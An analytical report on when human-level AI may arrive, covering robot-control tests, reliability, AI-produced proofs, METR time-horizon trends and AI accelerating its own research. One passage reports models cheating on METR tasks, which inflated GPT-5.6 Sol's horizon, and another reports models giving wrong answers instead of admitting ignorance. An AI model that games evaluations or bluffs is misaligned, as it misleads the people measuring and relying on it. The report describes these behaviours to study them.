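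Acting in the world is harder for language models than answering questions about it. Artificial Analysis tested nine models on ten household and industrial tasks in which they directed a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. All nine models got perfect scores for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also got perfect scores for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes. They had particular trouble with grasping. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by having the robot squeeze the box between its palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish they had been told was fragile.

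These failures fit LeCun's argument, but some of them come from the connection between model and robot. Astra stood the bottles up in 5 of 10 attempts with Robocurve's original software and in all 10 with the improved software. Anthropic similarly found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. A model may therefore correctly determine what should happen to a cup but still be unable to make the robot pick it up.

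The rate of improvement is some evidence against LeCun's view. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1 out of 100 on the humanoid test, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 and its successor 57.5. Robots with specialised software have also surprised experts. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, set a series of household challenges for robots in September 2025. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots completed them within months.

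Even so, robotics researchers disagree about whether general models will take over. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Zeyu Shen of Princeton told Understanding Robots that Astra is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes, while Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could eventually do both reasoning and movement. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) predicts that the remaining problems, including jobs that last for hours, durability, and safety around people, will take many years, perhaps decades, to solve. That could put AGI well beyond 2030 if the definition includes physical work, but it matters much less if the definition covers only cognitive tasks.

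### Reliability

Longer jobs are difficult partly because each step is another chance to fail. In Robots' Last Exam, a set of simulated jobs in places such as cafés and warehouses, nine models attempted 16 complete workflows with a realistic robot body and finished none of them. On 80 separate short tasks, the best model succeeded at 46. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* interprets this contrast as a sign that models struggle to coordinate actions over a long period. But failures on individual steps could explain it on their own. If each step succeeded 57.5% of the time, the best model's rate on the short tasks, a workflow of eight independent steps would succeed about 1% of the time, and we should expect zero successes out of 16.

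Reliability is also a problem on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries for an average of only 86% of the groups.

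If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it should get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Concentrated errors are easier for developers to work on than random ones, and less dangerous for users who know where to expect them.

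The exam supports Marcus's observation that very capable models make elementary mistakes. It does not show how common these mistakes are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once and the failure looked absurd. People make careless mistakes too, so 86% is not necessarily below human level. The gap between what a model can do and what it does consistently was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst, which suggests that the gap shrinks as models improve.

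Reliability also requires knowing when not to answer. Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. This rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. That is fast progress, but the rate is still higher than most clients would accept from a professional.

### Original ideas

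Ben Goertzel objected in September that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself. Hassabis similarly said at Davos that AI must also come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which is much harder than solving problems posed by others.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has proposed a mechanism for this failure. He distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, deduction, which derives consequences from assumptions, and abduction, which proposes a new assumption to explain the evidence. According to *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), he believes that language models have mastered induction and are getting better at deduction, but are structurally incapable of the "jump" to new axioms. Einstein made such a jump by imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel. Zahavy thinks such jumps depend on simulating physical experience, which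 language models cannot do.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies that a body may help with such leaps but does not seem necessary for all of them. For example, someone can notice that two separately developed theories have the same structure without imagining any sensation. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) adds that one documented counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim that something cannot be done. One candidate is Co-Scientist, an AI system that, according to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), has generated hypotheses with predictions that laboratory experiments later confirmed.

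*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* also tested part of the jump, the ability to abandon a familiar answer when new conditions rule it out. Three leading models gave the familiar answer in 106 of 108 trials where it was appropriate, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 trials where it wasn't. But the experimenters supplied the new conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out which assumption to give up.

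The mathematical results of late 2026 are much stronger evidence. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof uses a completely new construction.

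On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof had more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent checks a week later.

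On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every suitably well-behaved operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of the space in place, as a rotation in three dimensions always does with its axis. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), Claude constructed an operation that leaves no such part in place.

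No model could have recalled these proofs from its training data, because they did not yet exist. They are also evidence against the idea that models have mastered deduction but cannot invent, since deduction can confirm that a construction works but does not show which one to try. Goertzel's remark about Astra does not apply to these results, because neither he nor anyone else had obtained them before.

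These results don't show whether AI can choose good questions, because people posed all three problems long ago. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) links discovery to hallucination, since a model has to go beyond its training data to produce either. In mathematics, a proof checker can easily discard the false attempts, but most fields have no equivalent. Inc. Russia describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with Astra in November, and physicists are still debating the theory. In another study, agents had six days and $3,000 each to do their own AI research. According to R&D World, they ran experiments competently but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.

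LeCun can accept the proofs because he expects language models to be good at mathematics. But if his claim that "language is easy" covers a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for 167 years, it becomes harder to test. Marcus has long favoured hybrid systems, and a language model that works with a proof checker is one. But the checker only rejects errors, so the ideas still have to come from the model or the mathematician.

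### Why uneven abilities make "human level" hard to date

A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to load a dishwasher. When abilities are this uneven, we can infer little about a model's weakest abilities from its best results. Even an average over many tasks can mislead. Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots, in *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, found that Astra did very well at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and badly at precise movements. If the set had included a couple more precision tasks, Astra might not have ranked first.

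The predicted date of AGI also depends on how many abilities the definition requires. Suppose that work consists of ten abilities, and that AI reaches human level at six of them by 2026 and at the others in 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2036. AGI then arrives in 2026 if it requires most of the abilities, in 2030 if it requires nine, and in 2036 if it requires all ten. Forecasters could agree on all these dates and still disagree by ten years about when AGI will arrive. Brockman expects AGI to be uneven but to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, whereas Hassabis insists that it must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists.

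Requiring every ability also makes a date much less certain. If each of the five abilities in this section had an independent 80% chance of reaching human level by the end of 2030, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33%. If one advance would bring all five to human level, the chance could be as high as 80%. Forecasters therefore need to know how far the gaps have a common cause, and they cannot learn this from correlations between benchmark scores.

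The list of gaps may also be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues began their exam by collecting mistakes users had posted on social media after new models came out. People discover many weaknesses only when they give a model work nobody had thought to test. A forecaster who requires human-level performance at everything therefore has to allow for failures not yet found.

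## Extending measured trends to 2027-2030

Forecasters who expect the remaining gaps to close without a breakthrough usually extend a trend. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, a measure that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. To get a date from the trend, a forecaster also has to choose a target length. The target here is 2,000 hours, roughly a work year, at 80% success, which stands in for AGI in the economic sense of AI that can do most paid cognitive work.

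### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

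Each model then attempts every task six times, working as an agent with tools and a limit on time and output. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Those two points give b = 1, so the model should succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

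Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% reliability is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. On the same curve, Mythos Preview's horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, requiring 99% reliability would delay the date but not rule it out.

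A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

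METR also does not count work as a long task just because there is a lot of it. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new bug.

### The latest estimates and the November update

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026, it introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth on the new tasks at about tenfold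 a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar pace. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five points on the index. The index has risen by about 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. These estimates are only partly independent of METR's trend, since the five-point figure comes from METR's horizons.

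The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so METR had little evidence about where it would start to fail. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

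METR therefore needed harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update on 20 November. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, slightly longer than 3.6 months.

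The update also tested models' judgment on tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design that meets this minimum standard is presumably not always worth using. A doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal ratings a year apart, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check. Forecasters can extend the measured trend for checkable tasks, but they have no comparable trend for tasks that require judgment.

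### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time needed to reach a target is

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 35 hours to 2,000 hours is a factor of 57, or 5.8 doublings, which take 21 months at 3.6 months each. Starting in November 2026, the trend would reach 2,000 hours in August 2028. If the starting value is 16 minutes instead, the factor is 7,500, or 12.9 doublings, which take 46 months and move the date to September 2030.

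The 35-hour and 16-minute figures are both for 80% success. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, and 35 hours is the midpoint of that range. METR did not measure it. The 16 minutes comes from *The Real World vs the Graphs*, in which the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's records of how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He gives about nine minutes for tasks inside Google.

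Todd's estimate of 35 hours is probably a 50% horizon, so it should not be used directly in a calculation about 80% success. Naam calculates that the benchmark-based estimate at 80% is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, or about 9 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon, and applying that ratio to Todd's estimate also gives about 9 hours. Starting from 9 hours instead of 35 moves the date from August 2028 to March 2029.

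Naam also argues that the horizon grows more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. The table shows the same calculation with METR's original doubling time of seven months, and with a doubling time that rises from 3.6 to seven months at the end of 2027.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.6 months until the end of 2027, then 7 | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 hours (Todd's estimate, taken as 80%) | August 2028 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
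| 9 hours (benchmark-based, at 80%) | March 2029 | May 2030 | June 2031 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's internal tasks) | September 2030 | May 2033 | May 2034 |
| 9 minutes (Google's internal tasks) | December 2030 | October 2033 | November 2034 |

The slowdown in the middle column follows an argument in *METR Time Horizons*. Developers recently sped up progress by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving practice problems. They could increase this training many times over as long as it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. The essay forecast that this would happen in 2026 or 2027.

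Errors in the starting horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as known exactly. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months in the forecast.

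The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had timed stronger people on harder tasks, making long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### What OpenAI's internal data show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Such large gains in seven months seem hard to reconcile with Naam's account of slow growth.

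This is probably because the curve became flatter. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to the two results for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, doubling every 19 months. At these rates, the 50% horizon would reach a work year in late 2030, and the 80% horizon would reach it around 2046.

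Neither date deserves much confidence, because the curve is fitted to only two points and a horizon of 16 minutes is far below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate it. But the calculation shows that METR's finding of similar growth at 50% and 80% success may not hold for real work. Part of the reason may be that some requests are impossible. If 10% of them were, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

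The results also depend on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work of the same length, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR's professionals come to a task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A task that takes 16 minutes at OpenAI could then take one of those testers up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The 33-fold gap between the benchmark and OpenAI's data is about five doublings, and the difference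 in background could account for up to 3.3 of them. The rest would come from factors such as unclear goals and results that no program can score.

The two figures conflict less than Naam implies when he calls the charts "wrong". But his is the better starting point for predicting what employers will do, because a company compares an AI with its experienced staff. A forecaster who starts from the benchmark to estimate when AI can do a year of an experienced employee's work may have to add up to 3.3 doublings, or another year at the recent pace.

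The 2,000-hour target is also questionable. Few people spend a year on one indivisible task, and many jobs consist of pieces that take a week or less. If the target is 40 hours, Todd's estimate implies that AI has almost reached it. Starting from OpenAI's 16 minutes, AI would reach it in January 2029 at the faster pace and early 2031 at the slower one. Marcus makes the opposite complaint, that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years. Both descriptions fit some jobs, so the choice of target can change the date by more than a year even when forecasters agree about the data.

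### From software tasks to general ability

The dates above assume that the exponential trend continues for at least six more doublings. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, but found no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the lack of a slowdown can't show how far the trend will go. Testing the trend directly will also become harder, since timing one person on a 2,000-hour task takes a year.

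A forecast of AGI depends on progress on checkable software tasks carrying over to other work. It may not carry over fully, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Tasks with checkable answers are also easy to put in benchmarks, so developers improve their models most on the kind of task researchers can measure best.

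Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not be general. The paper found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, but it had too little early data to be confident. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, but cautioned that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

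Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's measure "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, and none requires cooperating or competing with others. Few involve a scarce resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

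METR accepts much of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its own experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

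Other organisations have found the same gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Still, Witkin's conclusion is too strong. A gap between benchmarks and real work would make the trend useless only if AI performance on real work were not also improving, and it clearly is. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, and results on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects have improved faster.

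METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in another field is a thousand times shorter than in software, and both double every 3.6 months, that field reaches any given horizon three years after software does. If software reached a work year by August 2028, the other field would reach it by August 2031. If the other field's horizon instead doubles every seven months, starting from a thousandth of 35 hours, it reaches a work year in early 2036.

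## AI that speeds up AI research, and what could hold it back

Extending a trend at a constant pace assumes that AI itself won't change the pace. AI companies already use their models for much of their programming and some of their research. If better AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI, human-level AI could arrive well ahead of the trend. METR (2026) notes that some people call any feedback of this kind recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without human help. A forecaster mainly needs to know how strong the feedback is.

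### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half the computing power to train an equally capable model, and let R be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

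Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. R then rises in step with A, so

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. Suppose AI does all the research, λ = 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months if β = 0.5, but 24 and 48 months if β = 2. In this model, then, whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on the ratio, whereas I. J. Good thought in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

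People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition for today's AI. They estimate λ/β by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. They also find that multiplying computing power by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 would add the same amount.

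On these figures, the break-even point is a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra ECI point. Efficiency then eventually rises by about 15% too, which adds 0.15 × 6.5, or about one more point. Above 15%, progress can accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, because Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity while its models improved by 16 points (1.09^16 is about 4). They think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

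Feedback below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9%, each point of progress leads to another 0.585 points, which lead to another 0.34, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. Progress could therefore be more than twice as fast as without AI's help while still depending on a growing supply of people and chips.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold improvement, which covers all stages of training. With that figure, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Their finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

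### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on a real company comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and spending on agents, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

In METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain guess that about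 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI.

Forecasters combined the two figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the 80% were exactly right, the 95% interval would give anything from 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast.

Making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast would take much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, and AI has mainly helped with the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency triples. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

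Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR did disagree with the company's account, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

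The comparison also depends on the starting period. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. With all developers included, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. If AI were responsible for 80% of that acceleration too, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the rise to spending and other inputs. METR's finding about training compute does not settle whether they are right, because companies also spend heavily on running AI agents. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That was 62% more than in September. Another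 year of monthly growth at that rate would multiply the bill by more than 300, so this source of acceleration cannot last long. If Imas and Garicano are right, the recent speed-up is weaker evidence of what AI could sustain on a fixed budget.

### How much AI helps researchers

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

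OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. OpenAI is a different company with different models, but asking people what they would give up probably produces more careful answers than asking them to estimate a productivity multiple.

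Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that the increase still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

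METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, measured the speed-up by experiment instead of relying on people's impressions. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

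The pilot compares a newer model with an older one, which is the comparison the feedback condition requires, though it does not show how much AI helps compared with no AI. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15% more productivity per ECI point, and at that rate a speed-up of 1.8 times corresponds to about four points. The result is therefore above the threshold only if Fable 5 is less than about four points better than Opus 4.6. Even then, it would not be enough to show that acceleration would sustain itself, because making a script faster is the kind of checkable task AI does best, and working time is only one input to research.

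AI still seems far from replacing researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its members later expected the takeover of research to take longer. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

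In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They changed their minds because of METR's report. They put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of their original scenario, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

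| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity reports | Self-reported gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
| Gain per ECI point | Each point adds more productivity than the last, at a steadily rising rate | July or December 2027 |
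| Tom Davidson's simple model | AI research can sustain its own acceleration without more chips | During 2027 |
| Filtered simulations | AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company and the second uses the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. The fourth gives December if those reports are accurate, and July if nearly all the acceleration happened in the past year. Davidson's model assumes a condition that Cunningham and colleagues think AI has not yet met. However, the first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late.

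The last method gives the earliest date. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. But before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. The remaining runs are therefore unusually fast, and selecting them this way ignores the uncertainty in the 1.7 estimate. If the true figure were 1.3, many slower runs would match. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

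The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasters were right to move their dates earlier after such a result, but a move from "before 2029" to 2027 based on one largely redacted report could easily be reversed.

An AI that is superhuman at AI research would not necessarily be an AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities, so AI research could accelerate for some time before AI could do most other jobs.

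### The time and computing power that experiments need

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and faster thinking does not make a test run faster. Suppose a project takes three weeks of planning, coding and analysis and one week of running an experiment. If AI reduces the planning, coding and analysis to almost nothing, the project goes nearly four times as fast. If the experiment takes three of the four weeks, AI can speed up the project by at most a third.

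Experiments also use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to final training runs. Millions of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips if researchers and computing power can easily replace each other, but if each is of little use without the other, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

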